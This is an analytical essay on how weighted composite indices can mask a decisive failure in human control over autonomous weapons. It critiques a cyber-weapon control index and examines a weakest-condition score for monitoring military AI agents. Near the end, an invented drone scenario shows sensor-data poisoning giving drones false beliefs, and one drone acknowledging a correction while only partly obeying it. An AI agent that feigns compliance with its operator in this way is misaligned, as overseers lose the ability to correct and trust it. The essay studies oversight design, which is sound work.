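The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's research centre, illustrates the same problem with countries. One country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators, and another scores 6 on all four. Their arithmetic means are equal, though life in the two places would be very different. Their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. A one-point gain also raises the geometric mean by a larger percentage when it starts from a lower score. If the uneven country raises one of its 1s to 2, its geometric mean grows by 19 per cent, while an extra point on one indicator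 raises the even country's by 4 per cent. For System A, raising the ability to intervene from 0.10 to 0.20 would lift the arithmetic mean from 0.78 to 0.80, but the geometric mean from 0.61 to 0.70.

The handbook describes the geometric mean as an in-between solution because it still permits some compensation. It advises index builders to decide openly whether they accept compensation at all. If they believe economic growth cannot make up for environmental damage, for example, the handbook considers neither the arithmetic nor the geometric mean suitable.

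### Weights are exchange rates

People usually choose weights by asking how important each condition is. Munda and Nardo (2005) argue in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* that this common practice is mistaken, because the weights in a sum can only be exchange rates, which set how much of one condition makes up for a loss in another.

In their proof, a weapon loses one unit on condition j, which lowers its total by wⱼ. A gain of S units on another condition r adds wᵣ × S, so it restores the total when S = wⱼ / wᵣ.

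Suppose an official gives the ability to intervene a weight of 0.30 and accountability a weight of 0.15, meaning only that the first matters twice as much. The exchange rate between them is 0.30 / 0.15 = 2, so a rise of 0.20 in accountability offsets a fall of 0.10 in the ability to intervene. The official has therefore agreed, perhaps without considering it, to give up some of the crew's power to stop the weapon in return for clearer records of who launched it.

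The rate is also constant. It is the same whether the ability to intervene falls from 0.90 to 0.80, meaning a good crew becomes slightly slower, or from 0.10 to 0, meaning the crew can no longer stop the weapon.

Equal weights set every trade-off rate between conditions at one to one. System A scores 0.65 lower than System B on the ability to intervene and 0.20 higher on each of the four other conditions, a total of 0.80. The net advantage of 0.15, multiplied by the weight of 0.2, gives System A a lead of 0.03. If the weight on intervention rises above about 0.235 and the other conditions share the rest equally, System B moves ahead. It's hard to see how general reflection on importance could settle whether the right weight is 0.20 or 0.24.

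Exchange rates also depend on the measuring scale, whereas importance should not. Suppose the score for intervention depends on how many seconds people need to stop the weapon, with 1 for an instant stop and 0 for sixty seconds. An extra delay of six seconds then lowers the score by 0.1. If the assessor decides that twenty seconds is already bad enough for a 0, the same delay lowers it by 0.3. If the weights stay the same, offsetting each second of delay now takes three times as large an improvement in any other condition, although nobody has changed their mind about what matters. Munda and Nardo give the example of an index that trades protected species against national income. If income is measured per person instead of as a national total, the index's builders have to change the weights to keep the same trade-off. Converting every measurement to a common scale does not remove the problem,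 because the exchange rate then depends on which measurements are assigned to the ends of the scale.

They recommend the "trade-off method", in which a judge considers two cases that differ on only two conditions and adjusts one score until neither case seems better. Calculating the weights for five conditions takes four of these judgments. An officer could probably say how much extra training would make up for a three-second delay in stopping a munition, but might say that no amount of accountability would make up for being unable to stop it over a town. In that case no finite exchange rate exists, and the officer is treating the ability to intervene as necessary, at least over towns. This is an advantage of the method, because it brings out the veto before a total score can hide it.

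Munda and Nardo add that the method works only if the judge knows the scores with certainty, which will rarely be the case when judging a weapon.

Weights can express importance in another kind of procedure, which compares cases condition by condition and ignores the size of each difference. Munda and Nardo call these procedures non-compensatory because a huge advantage on one condition counts no more than a tiny one. The name could mislead a ministry into thinking that strengths on other conditions cannot offset a failure on one. System A beats System B on four conditions out of five, so with equal weights it wins by 0.8 to 0.2, even though its crew cannot stop the weapon. For System B to win, the ability to intervene would need more than half of the total weight. The OECD handbook warns against giving any indicator that much, since it would then decide every comparison alone.

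### Scores that people can add

Adding scores also assumes that the numbers measure amounts. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences represent equal amounts. A ratio scale, such as kilograms, also has a true zero.

A weighted sum needs interval scales with comparable units, so that a step of 0.1 in understanding has a definite size relative to a step of 0.1 in the ability to intervene. The OECD handbook shows how easily a sum can fail this requirement, using an index of temperature and humidity in which each figure is divided by the highest value for any country. One country's total rises slightly from one year to the next if temperatures are in Celsius, but falls if the same temperatures are in Fahrenheit.

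Assessors of human control will often have only words such as "poor", "fair" and "good". Suppose one weapon is poor on one condition and good on another, while a second weapon is fair on both. To add these findings, the assessor must turn the words into numbers:

| Numbers for poor, fair, good | Poor and good | Fair and fair |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 5 | 6 |

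Every row keeps the words in the same order, but the weapons tie in one row and each weapon wins in one of the others. Taking the minimum avoids this problem, because "fair" is better than "poor" whatever numbers are assigned to them. It requires only that "fair" mean the same standard on both conditions.

Decimal scores can hide how much a ranking depends on the way an assessor converts words into numbers. If the assessor of System A had written 0.90 instead of 0.95 for "excellent", the system's arithmetic mean would have been 0.74, and System B would have scored higher.

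Even with perfect scales, a sum requires what the handbook calls preference independence, meaning that the trade-off between two conditions must not depend on the level of any other. The handbook's counterexample is air pollution, where several acidifying gases together harm plants much more than the sum of their separate effects. The conditions of human control interact in a similar way. When the school bus turns into the road, understanding the munition helps only a crew that can stop it. The value of understanding therefore depends on the ability to intervene, which a sum cannot represent.

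### Counting one merit twice

Conditions can also produce one another. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), by the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik, draws on statements and papers from 2013 to 2021 to identify five elements of control: awareness of the weapon and its surroundings, "weaponeering" (the decision whether to use this weapon), control of the context, predictability, and accountability. Context control includes limits on targets, area and time. It may also include a live link that lets an operator intervene, though Kwik notes that experts disagree about whether control requires one.

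Kwik mainly criticizes earlier lists for presenting these elements as separate demands. In Kwik's framework, awareness informs both the choice of weapon and the limits on its use. Awareness and limits together make prediction possible. All of these support accountability, because a commander who understood the weapon, foresaw its effects and chose to launch it cannot easily deny responsibility.

These causal links distort a weighted sum. Suppose better training raises System B's score for understanding by 0.20, which in turn raises its scores for prediction and accountability by 0.10 each. With equal weights of 0.2, the total rises by 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08. A better abort mechanism that raises only the score for ability to intervene, also by 0.20, adds 0.04. Understanding therefore has twice as much influence on the total as intervention, even though their nominal weights are equal.

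Whether this is double counting depends on why people care about each condition. The OECD handbook warns that two overlapping indicators give their common subject the sum of both weights, but also that not every correlation is duplication. In its example, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003 but might still measure different things. Similarly, a crew may understand a munition thoroughly but be unable to predict its effects in a crowded market. If understanding matters only because it helps people predict, an assessor who scores both counts it twice. If it also matters for responsibility, it may deserve its own weight.

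The way an assessor groups the conditions can change which system scores higher. Understanding, prediction and limits all help people control an attack before launch, and System A scores 0.95 on each. If the assessor treats them as one condition and weights it equally with the ability to intervene and accountability, System A's arithmetic mean is (0.95 + 0.10 + 0.95) / 3, or about 0.67. System B still scores 0.75. High scores can still fully compensate for low ones, but System A loses its lead because its strength in planning no longer counts three times.

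Kwik does allow some compensation. A commander who finds a weapon hard to understand can make up for it by restricting its use much more tightly. Kwik also quotes van den Boogaard and Roorda's view that a full capacity to decide on a weapon's use may "fully" compensate for not understanding its possible effects. That capacity protects civilians only if the commander uses it to leave the weapon behind, so it is more like a veto than a trade. In earlier work that Kwik cites, Kwik and Tom van Engers argued that a weapon may be too opaque for anyone to use lawfully. Tighter limits can therefore replace understanding only up to a point. A weighted sum goes much further, because it lets a high score on any condition offset a low score on any other.

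### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) faced the same choice of formula with its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income into one score for each country. In 2010 UNDP changed the index from an arithmetic mean to a geometric mean. The UN's *Technical note 1. Calculating the Human Development Index* explains that the old formula allowed perfect substitution between the three dimensions, which it calls one of the most serious criticisms of that formula.

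China, for example, scored 0.847 for life expectancy, 0.589 for education and 0.584 for income. The geometric mean is 0.663, slightly below the arithmetic mean of 0.673. Countries with uneven development lost the most, though the note reports only a moderate effect on rankings.

Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, objected to the trade-offs that the new formula created. He calculated how much extra income per person would keep a country's score constant if life expectancy fell by one year. The amount was about $9,000 in the richest countries and $0.51 in Zimbabwe. A policy that shortened the average Zimbabwean life by a year and raised annual income per person by 52 cents would therefore have raised the country's score. Average income in the richest country was 460 times Zimbabwe's, but the implied value of a year of life was over 17,000 times higher.

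This happens because the geometric mean responds to proportional changes, which is also what makes it attractive. A small gain on a very low score has a large effect. Zimbabwe's income was barely above the index's minimum of $163, so its income score was tiny and a few cents raised it by a large proportion. The formula gives the most protection to the lowest dimension, which in Zimbabwe was income, so very little extra income could offset the loss of years of life.

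System A has a similar problem. If engineers raise its score for the ability to intervene by half, from 0.10 to 0.15, its score for limits on targets, area and duration could fall from 0.95 to about 0.63 without changing the geometric mean. In an arithmetic mean, the same improvement would offset a fall of only 0.05. A manufacturer using the geometric mean could therefore add a weak abort function, greatly enlarge the search area, and report that human control was as good as before.

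The geometric mean also causes problems near zero. A single score of 0 makes the whole result 0, which amounts to a veto. The UN's index of gender inequality avoids this by recording a parliament with no women as 0.1 per cent female, according to its technical notes. Just above zero, differences too small for an assessor to detect have large effects. System A's geometric mean would be 0.38 if its ability to intervene were scored 0.01, and 0.24 if it were scored 0.001.

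Francisco Rodriguez defended the new index by arguing that such trade-offs were irrelevant to it and that calculating them was a mistake. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, found this puzzling, because Rodriguez also agreed that the old index was deficient for assuming constant trade-offs. Ravallion has the stronger argument, because anyone who rejects a formula for its trade-offs must be willing to examine those in its replacement.

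But *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* (Zambrano, 2017) found that the alternative Ravallion preferred gives more sensible trade-offs than the Human Development Index but less sensible rankings of countries. The two munitions show how a method can give a sensible ranking but a less sensible trade-off. The geometric mean puts System B ahead of System A, which seems right to anyone worried about the school bus, but it also lets a slightly better abort function make up for a much larger search area.

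## How a weighted total can hide a decisive deficiency

Trade-offs between conditions matter most when the total decides whether anyone may use the weapon. Suppose a ministry adopts the equally weighted index and sets a pass mark of 0.75. System A passes with 0.78, and an official who reads only the total will not see that the crew can hardly stop the munition after launch. This is a masked deficiency, a failure on one condition that a passing total hides. System A would fail at a pass mark of 0.80, so masking depends on the pass mark as well as the weights.

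*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, October 2026) proposes an index and publishes its weights, its pass mark and every score. Readers can therefore calculate how far high scores on some conditions can hide a low score on another.

### An index for cyber weapons

The index covers software that a state uses as a weapon. Nayak and colleagues call such software autonomous if it selects its own targets and actions, within limits that the state has authorised, and nobody approves each engagement in real time. They score it from 0 to 1 on five conditions:

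| Condition | Weight | A score of 0 means | A score of 1 means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | 0.25 | Nobody documented how the system behaves before deployment | Its behaviour is known across all the circumstances of its deployment |
| Predict | 0.25 | The state cannot see how the system will select targets when authorising it | The state can list the possible targets in advance |
| Override | 0.30 | There is no way to abort | A designated operator can abort at any moment |
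| Time | 0.10 | An action is irreversible as soon as the state can observe it | Hours or more pass before the action is irreversible |
| Audit | 0.10 | No log of individual actions survives | A body outside the unit that deployed the system can review a full log |

Two conditions also have a description for 0.5. Understand gets this score if someone has specified what the system can do but nobody has analysed its emergent behaviour (behaviour its designers did not directly specify). Override gets it if aborting depends on a channel that may be unavailable during the operation, such as a classified command link. Assessors interpolate between these fixed points.

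The total is the weighted arithmetic mean, so three points of Audit replace one point of Override.

If public reports don't mention a condition, the assessor uses the lower fixed point. This biases the scores towards the paper's finding that none of the real operations it studied was under adequate control, because it counts a missing report as missing control. Nayak and colleagues mistakenly write that the bias runs against that finding.

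### Why Override weighs most

Nayak and colleagues give several reasons for weighting Override at 0.30, including the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. This supports including Override in the index, but it doesn't show that Override matters more than the rest. The law, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists this ability as one of five and does not rank them. The others include understanding the system's capacities and limitations and interpreting its output correctly.

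They also cite the ICRC's 2021 position, which arguably points the other way. The ICRC recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It mentioned timely intervention and deactivation only among the restrictions on weapons that would remain legal. Understanding and prediction therefore come closer to a veto in that document than the ability to intervene does.

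Nayak and colleagues' third authority is the briefing by Roff and Moyes, which they read as making the chance to intervene part of the definition of control. Roff and Moyes treated timely human action and the potential for timely intervention as a single element. Nayak and colleagues divide it into Override and Time, with a combined weight of 0.40, and this division has an odd effect on which weapons pass.

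Finally, they cite a study in which two panels of experts from military operations, foreign policy, NGOs and industry discussed an armed autonomous aircraft protecting soldiers. They report that the values the panels selected most consistently were human control, predictability and accountability, which correspond to Override, Predict and Audit. The study had only twelve usable sets of answers, and participants also considered safety, proportionality, responsibility, reliability and explainability relevant. If the study were used to set weights, it would provide no clear reason to count Override three times as much as Audit.

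Nayak and colleagues concede that the study shows only which values people consider important. They found no published research that had asked experts for relative weights on these five conditions. They call their own weights illustrative and propose that a panel of 8 to 15 experts set them instead. That would be an improvement, but a high total could still hide a decisive deficiency. In *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index*, da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026) find that setting weights through public participation makes the trade-offs explicit and the index more legitimate, but a weighted sum still lets high scores offset low ones unless its builders add restrictions such as vetoes.

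### Eleven operations and an invented system

Nayak and colleagues scored eleven cyber operations that governments or major security firms have attributed to states. They left out three other incidents, two in which investigators had found human operators directing the actions and one carried out by criminals. They also invented a twelfth case, a well-governed system for defending a state's own networks. It has passed a public legal review, it may not disrupt or destroy anything outside those networks, legislators review its logged actions every 30 days, and an operator has a real-time kill switch.

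| Case | Total | Override | Understand | Predict | Time | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volt Typhoon (2024) | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Stuxnet (2010) | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Industroyer (2016) | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Olympic Destroyer (2018) | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| AcidRain (2022) | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
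| WhisperGate (2022) | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| NotPetya (2017) | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Shamoon (2012) | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Triton (2017) | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| WannaCry (2017) | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Industroyer2 (2022) | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Invented defensive system | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

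Volt Typhoon was a Chinese campaign that kept access to parts of America's critical infrastructure for at least five years. Its weighted total is 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.61 + 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.6605, which rounds to the published 0.66. The other totals also follow from the scores.

The pass mark is 0.875, which depends on assumptions about how likely the target is to be civilian and how far military advantage must outweigh harm. All eleven operations score well below it. The invented system passes, but it fails when language models do the scoring instead.

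### Was Override always the weak point?

Nayak and colleagues write that Override is "the binding constraint in every documented case", whatever the weights. If they mean that Override has the lowest score in every case, their table contradicts the claim. In NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukrainian tax software and did about $10 billion of damage, Override scored 0.29 and Predict 0.15. In WannaCry, ransomware that hit Britain's National Health Service, the scores were 0.28 and 0.10. Override had the second-highest score in both cases. Industroyer2, which targeted electrical substations, scored 0.18 on Override and 0.15 on Predict. In Olympic Destroyer, Override tied with Audit, which leaves seven operations in which Override alone was lowest.

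The claim holds if "binding" describes the condition that most lowers an operation's weighted total relative to a reference system. Nayak and colleagues use a reference system that scores 0.85 on four conditions and about 0.93 on Override. If each shortfall from the reference is multiplied by the condition's weight, Override lowers the total most for all eleven operations. For NotPetya, Override lowers it by 0.30 × 0.64, or about 0.19, and Predict lowers it by 0.25 × 0.70, or about 0.18. Under this definition, however, the pattern does depend on the weights.

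The scores may be wrong instead. Nayak and colleagues write that NotPetya had no built-in abort, and by their own criteria a system with no way to abort scores 0 on Override. That would reduce NotPetya's total to 0.14, the lowest of all. Industroyer2's Predict score may be too low. MITRE (2023), an organisation that catalogues malicious software, reports that the program worked through a hard-coded list of network addresses. Whoever wrote the list could presumably have named the targets in advance, which should earn a Predict score near 1. A score of 1 would raise Industroyer2's total to 0.40 and move it from last place to third. A fixed list also makes it less clear that the program selected its own targets, as the definition of an autonomous cyber weapon requires.

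With both corrections, Override would be the lowest score in NotPetya and Industroyer2, leaving WannaCry as the only operation in which it is not. Neither correction would bring any operation close to the pass mark.

### How low can one score fall?

The pass mark allows a weapon to lose up to 0.125 points from a perfect total of 1. Suppose a weapon is perfect on every condition except one. If that condition has weight w and score x, the total is (1 − w) + wx. For a pass mark M, the weapon passes if

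x ≥ 1 − (1 − M) / w.

For Understand and Predict, the lowest passing score is 1 − 0.125 / 0.25 = 0.50. For Override it is 1 − 0.125 / 0.30, or about 0.58. For Time and Audit the formula gives −0.25, so no score on either one is low enough by itself to fail the weapon. A condition whose weight is no greater than 1 − M has no veto, because even a zero lowers the total by no more than the weapon can lose and still pass.

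Perfect scores are unlikely, so the table also shows how low one score can fall when the other four are 0.95. The floors are the reference system's scores.

| Condition | Lowest passing score, others at 1.00 | Lowest passing score, others at 0.95 | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand or Predict | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Override | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Time or Audit | 0 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

A weapon that scores 0 for Time and full marks on every other condition has a total of 0.90 and passes comfortably. It earns full marks for Override because its operator can press a stop button at any moment. But each action is irreversible by the time anyone can see it, so the button can only prevent later actions. If the weapon shuts down a hospital's network in a single action, pressing the button will not help the patients.

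This combination of scores is plausible. Nayak and colleagues also apply their index qualitatively to the software that recommends posts on a large online platform. They rate its Override as high, because engineers can undo a change within minutes, and its Time as low, because people see the posts almost as soon as the software ranks them.

The opposite weapon leaves hours to intervene but has no way to abort. It scores 1 for Time and 0 for Override, so its total is 0.70 and it fails. An operator can't prevent the harmful action with either weapon, yet only one passes, because the index separates two things that are useful only together. If an assessor treated timely intervention as one condition, as Roff and Moyes did, and gave it the combined weight of 0.40, a weapon would need to score at least 0.69 on that condition to pass, even with perfect scores elsewhere. A weapon that left no time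 to intervene would then fail.

A weapon that leaves no record of its individual actions, and so scores 0 on Audit, can also pass the assessment. If it damaged a water plant, investigators might not be able to tell why it had selected that target. Nayak and colleagues present Audit as their version of tracing, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven considered necessary for control.

The passing score of 0.50 for Understand is perhaps the most worrying, because it means that nobody has analysed the system's emergent behaviour. In its 2026 position paper, the ICRC again calls for a ban on weapons that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and gives the example of machine learning that changes how a weapon functions after activation. A reviewer of such a weapon needs to know about its emergent behaviour.

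If every possible target is civilian, the pass mark rises to 0.98. The total can still hide deficiencies, but only much smaller ones. A weapon with otherwise perfect scores then needs at least 0.92 for Understand or Predict, 0.93 for Override and 0.80 for Time or Audit.

### The same fault in other fields

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, examines a related problem in software that reads invoices and bank statements. Such software may copy nearly every character correctly and still record a payment of 480,000 as income. Lonkar proves that any weighted arithmetic mean of two or more conditions can rank one system above another that does better on the condition that matters most.

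Lonkar proves that a weighted total can hide a decisive deficiency by comparing two systems. The first scores 0 on the critical condition and 1 on everything else, so its total is 1 − w, where w is the critical condition's weight. The second gets the same score b on everything. If b is between 0 and 1 − w, the system that fails the critical condition ranks higher. With Nayak and colleagues' weights, a cyber weapon with no way to abort but full scores on the other four conditions would get 0.70 and outrank one that scored 0.69 on all five.

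That result concerns rankings, and neither weapon would meet a pass mark of 0.875. A pass mark can therefore exclude a weapon that ranks higher despite failing a condition, provided that condition has enough weight. Lonkar concludes that a total may rank systems that already meet the essential requirements but should not determine whether they meet them.

Researchers who study water quality call masking "eclipsing". In *A comprehensive review of water quality indices for lotic and lentic ecosystems*, Mogane, Masebe and colleagues (2023) say it occurs when the total is within its accepted limit but at least one measurement, such as the concentration of a pollutant, exceeds its own. Oregon originally rated its rivers with a weighted arithmetic mean in which dissolved oxygen had a weight of 0.4, and later changed the formula partly because of eclipsing. Mogane and colleagues also describe the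 opposite fault, "ambiguity", in which the total exceeds its limit although no single measurement does.

### A pass mark made from floors

Nayak and colleagues' pass mark rules out ambiguity but allows eclipsing. The pass mark is the reference system's total, so it is a weighted average of the floors: 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.933 = 0.875.

In general, let f₁, f₂, … fₙ be the floors and let M = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ. If a weapon meets every floor, each term of its total is at least as large as the corresponding term of M, so the total is at least M. A weapon with a total below M has therefore missed at least one floor.

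Reaching the passing total doesn't guarantee that a weapon meets every floor. If a weapon scores exactly at the floor on every condition and its score on condition j drops by a small amount d, the total falls by wⱼd. Raising its score on another condition r by wⱼd / wᵣ restores the total, as long as that score has room to rise. The weapon then passes with a score below the floor on condition j.

The weighted total passes every weapon that a conjunctive rule with the same floors would pass, but it can also pass a weapon that falls below one of those floors. For a ministry that wants to keep uncontrollable weapons out of service, wrongly passing a weapon is a worse mistake than wrongly failing one.

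Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that a passing total can hide a deficiency, and they give a counterexample. A system that scores 0.60 on Override and 1 on everything else has a total of 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.88. It passes, although its Override score is far below the floor of 0.93. They therefore call a passing total "necessary-direction evidence, not a certificate of compliance" and require each condition to be checked separately against its floor.

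Setting a minimum score for each of the five conditions is the right remedy, but it makes the total unnecessary for authorising a weapon. A weapon that meets all five minimums will always pass on the total too, and one that misses any of them should fail whatever its total. Using the total doesn't save work either, since an assessor needs all five scores to calculate it. Assessors can still use it to rank weapons or show whether one has improved.

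Their proposed treaty text omits the separate check. It makes a state that authorises an autonomous cyber weapon responsible for the harm the weapon causes, unless the state can show that the weapon's total exceeded the pass mark at deployment and that the harm came from an action outside its programmed limits. The system in the counterexample, with its total of 0.88, could meet the first condition. If the weapon then exceeded its programmed limits, the state might avoid responsibility even though nobody stopped the weapon because its abort was unreliable.

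Raising the pass mark enough to prevent eclipsing would introduce ambiguity, because the index would then fail some weapons that meet every floor. With these weights and floors, the mark would have to be 0.985 to exclude every masked deficiency, since a weapon just below the floor on Time can score almost that much. The invented defensive system would then fail with its total of 0.91, although it meets every floor (Predict only just).

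### "Traded away for a higher total"

Elsewhere, Nayak and colleagues seem to deny that their index lets high scores compensate for low ones. They prove that the total always lies between a weapon's lowest and highest scores, and that raising any score never lowers the total. From this they conclude that "no dimension can be traded away for a higher total".

The proof is correct, but the conclusion is true only in the very weak sense that a state can't raise its total merely by making a weapon harder to stop. That isn't a trade, since a trade also involves getting something in return.

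A state can raise a system's total score while giving up part of its ability to stop that system. Suppose engineers weaken the kill switch in the invented system, so that Override falls from 0.95 to 0.80, which lowers the total by 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.045. They also improve testing until Understand and Predict both reach 1, which adds 0.25 × 0.09 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.06. The total rises from 0.91 to 0.925, even though Override has dropped from just above its floor to well below it.

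The property that Nayak and colleagues proved can't settle whether compensation is possible, because the arithmetic mean, which permits compensation, and the minimum, which doesn't, both have this property. To rule out compensation, they would have to show that gains on other conditions cannot make up for a loss on one, but their own counterexample shows that such gains can.

### Cases on which both rules agree

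Nayak and colleagues' findings about the eleven real operations have a good defence: masking can't have affected the verdicts. The highest score any operation received on any condition is 0.70, and the lowest floor is 0.85, so every operation misses all five floors. No operation has a high score that could offset its low ones. A conjunctive rule therefore fails them all, and so does the weighted index, whatever weights an expert panel might choose.

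The comparison with the invented system also doesn't depend on the weights. That system's lowest score is 0.85, so its total is higher than every real operation's under any weighting. Anyone who accepts the scores should accept that the real operations were under much poorer control than the invented system.

But for the same reason, the twelve cases can't show whether a weighted total is a good way to judge control. The two rules give different verdicts only when a weapon reaches the pass mark while missing a floor, which requires it to be strong on some conditions and weak on others. None of the cases is like this, because the real operations are all weak on every condition and the invented system is strong on every condition. Nayak and colleagues report that removing any one condition from the index leaves every verdict unchanged. They offer this as a sign of robustness, and the verdicts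 are robust in that sense, but it also means that an index with no Override condition would have given the same verdicts on these cases.

A useful test would need weapons that are well controlled in most respects and badly controlled in one. A likely source is autonomous cyber defence, where, according to Nayak and colleagues, systems often have no real-time override by design because their value lies in reacting faster than people can. They consider either accepting the low score, on the grounds that nobody could stop such a system if it misfired, or setting a separate threshold for defensive systems, with less emphasis on Override and higher standards for Audit and Predict.

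Higher standards for Predict might reasonably substitute for a reliable abort if people could foresee everything the system would do, as with the short-lived munition over a surveyed sea. A better audit could only help people find out afterwards why the system had cut off a hospital. A defensive system with no abort gets a total of at most 0.70 and fails under either rule. If the system has an unreliable abort that scores 0.60, it could pass on the total but would fail on the floor. None of the eleven real operations has a profile like that.

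## Scoring by the weakest condition

A weakest-condition score makes a system's total equal to its lowest condition score. The defensive system with the unreliable abort would therefore get a total of 0.60, however well it did on the other conditions.

If every condition has the same floor, this total gives the same verdicts as a conjunctive rule, because the lowest score reaches the floor only if all the others do. It also measures how far a failing weapon is from passing. The radio link did not change System A's verdict under a veto, but it would triple the system's weakest-condition score, so the ministry could see how much the link helped and how far the system still falls short.

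European water law uses both a graded score and a veto. A river or lake that misses any one of the law's standards does not have good status. A briefing by the EEB (2023), a network of environmental groups, calls this principle "one out, all out". According to *Uncertainty of chemical status in surface waters*, the indicator in the worst class decides the result. Ecological status has five classes, so the result is graded. Chemical status has only "good" and "below good", so a single pollutant above its limit acts as a veto.

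### The Control Quality Score

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a weakest-condition score for military AI agents. These are systems, usually built on language models, that interpret orders in ordinary language, make their own plans, use software tools and coordinate with each other. Nayak and colleagues score a cyber weapon once, whereas Sahoo wants software to recalculate the Control Quality Score throughout a mission. It has six metrics, each running from 0 (no control in that respect) to 1 (full control):

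| Metric | Calculation | Alert below |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | 1 minus the average distance between what operators meant by a set of instructions and what the agent understood | 0.7 |
| Correction | The change in behaviour after a correction as a share of the change the operator wanted, divided by a target and capped at 1 | 0.6 |
| Belief | 1 minus the largest gap between the agent's confidence and the operator's on any key question, as a share of a maximum gap | 0.6 |
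| Budget | The share that remains of an allowance for irreversible actions | 0.3 |
| Freshness | 1 minus the time since the operator last confirmed a summary of the agent's state, as a share of a maximum time | 0.5 |
| Swarm | The share of agents that respond correctly and behave as ordered | 0.7 |

Under the budget, every action has an irreversibility score, from 0 for actions such as reading a database to 1 for actions such as transmitting the authorisation to release a weapon. The agent adds up these scores as it acts. When the sum reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent must stop and ask for permission to continue.

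An alert warns the commander about a single metric. The total, which is the lowest of the six, determines how freely the agent may act:

| Total | Band | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal operations | Continue the mission |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated monitoring | Continue, with more frequent checks |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted autonomy | Take reversible actions only, with the budget frozen |
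| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal autonomy | Protect itself and hold position; anything else needs explicit authorisation |
| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Carry out a preset routine, such as returning to base or powering down |

Software outside the agent's own planning would enforce the restrictions, so the agent could not reason its way around them.

### Eight drones over a river

Sahoo illustrates the score with an invented mission in which eight surveillance drones watch a contested river crossing. Each drone has an irreversibility budget of 5.0.

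| Minute | Interpretation | Correction | Belief | Budget | Freshness | Swarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| 23 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| 28 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| 33 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| 45 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0.86 |

The mission begins in normal operations. At minute 23 an adversary feeds in false sensor data that suggest a valuable target near the crossing. Three drones accept the data as real, the belief metric drops to 0.64, and monitoring increases. At minute 28 the commander orders all the drones to disregard the target. Two of the three comply. The third acknowledges the order but redirects only 40 per cent of its sensor time, and the total falls to 0.58, which restricts all eight drones to reversible actions. By minute 33 the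 commander has made the third drone discard its false beliefs, and the total recovers to 0.71. At minute 45 it reaches 0.86 and normal operations resume. Sahoo gives no separate metrics for minute 45.

An equally weighted mean of the same metrics would have been 0.97 at the start, 0.87 at minute 23, 0.78 at minute 28 and 0.87 at minute 33. With Sahoo's bands, the drones would have stayed in normal operations while three of them pursued a target that didn't exist, and nothing would have restricted them when one disobeyed. The minimum is meant to prevent this masking, and in this scenario it does. But Sahoo made up the figures, so the scenario can only show how the formula behaves. Sahoo acknowledges that nobody has yet calibrated the six metrics on real systems.

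### The second deficit

The total of 0.58 is only the belief score, although Sahoo writes that it "reflected the compound effect" of belief and correction deteriorating together. If the third drone had obeyed perfectly and the correction metric had stayed at 0.90, the total would still have been 0.58. Sahoo also attributes the drop into restricted autonomy to the disobedient drone, but a correction score of 0.67 would by itself have left the drones in the band above.

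The mean reflects both deficits, but too weakly to matter. Between minutes 23 and 28, the fall in belief lowers it by 0.01 and the fall in correction by about 0.04.

A score that is supposed to measure how bad things are should get worse when a second condition fails, even though one failure is enough for a yes-or-no decision that the system is out of control. A drone with a false belief is less dangerous if it obeys corrections, because the operator can redirect it without changing the belief. If it also resists correction, the operator loses that remedy. The total also does not show how much repair is necessary. If the commander had fixed only the drone's beliefs, the total would have risen from 0.58 to only 0.67, held there by a second problem that the earlier total did not reflect.

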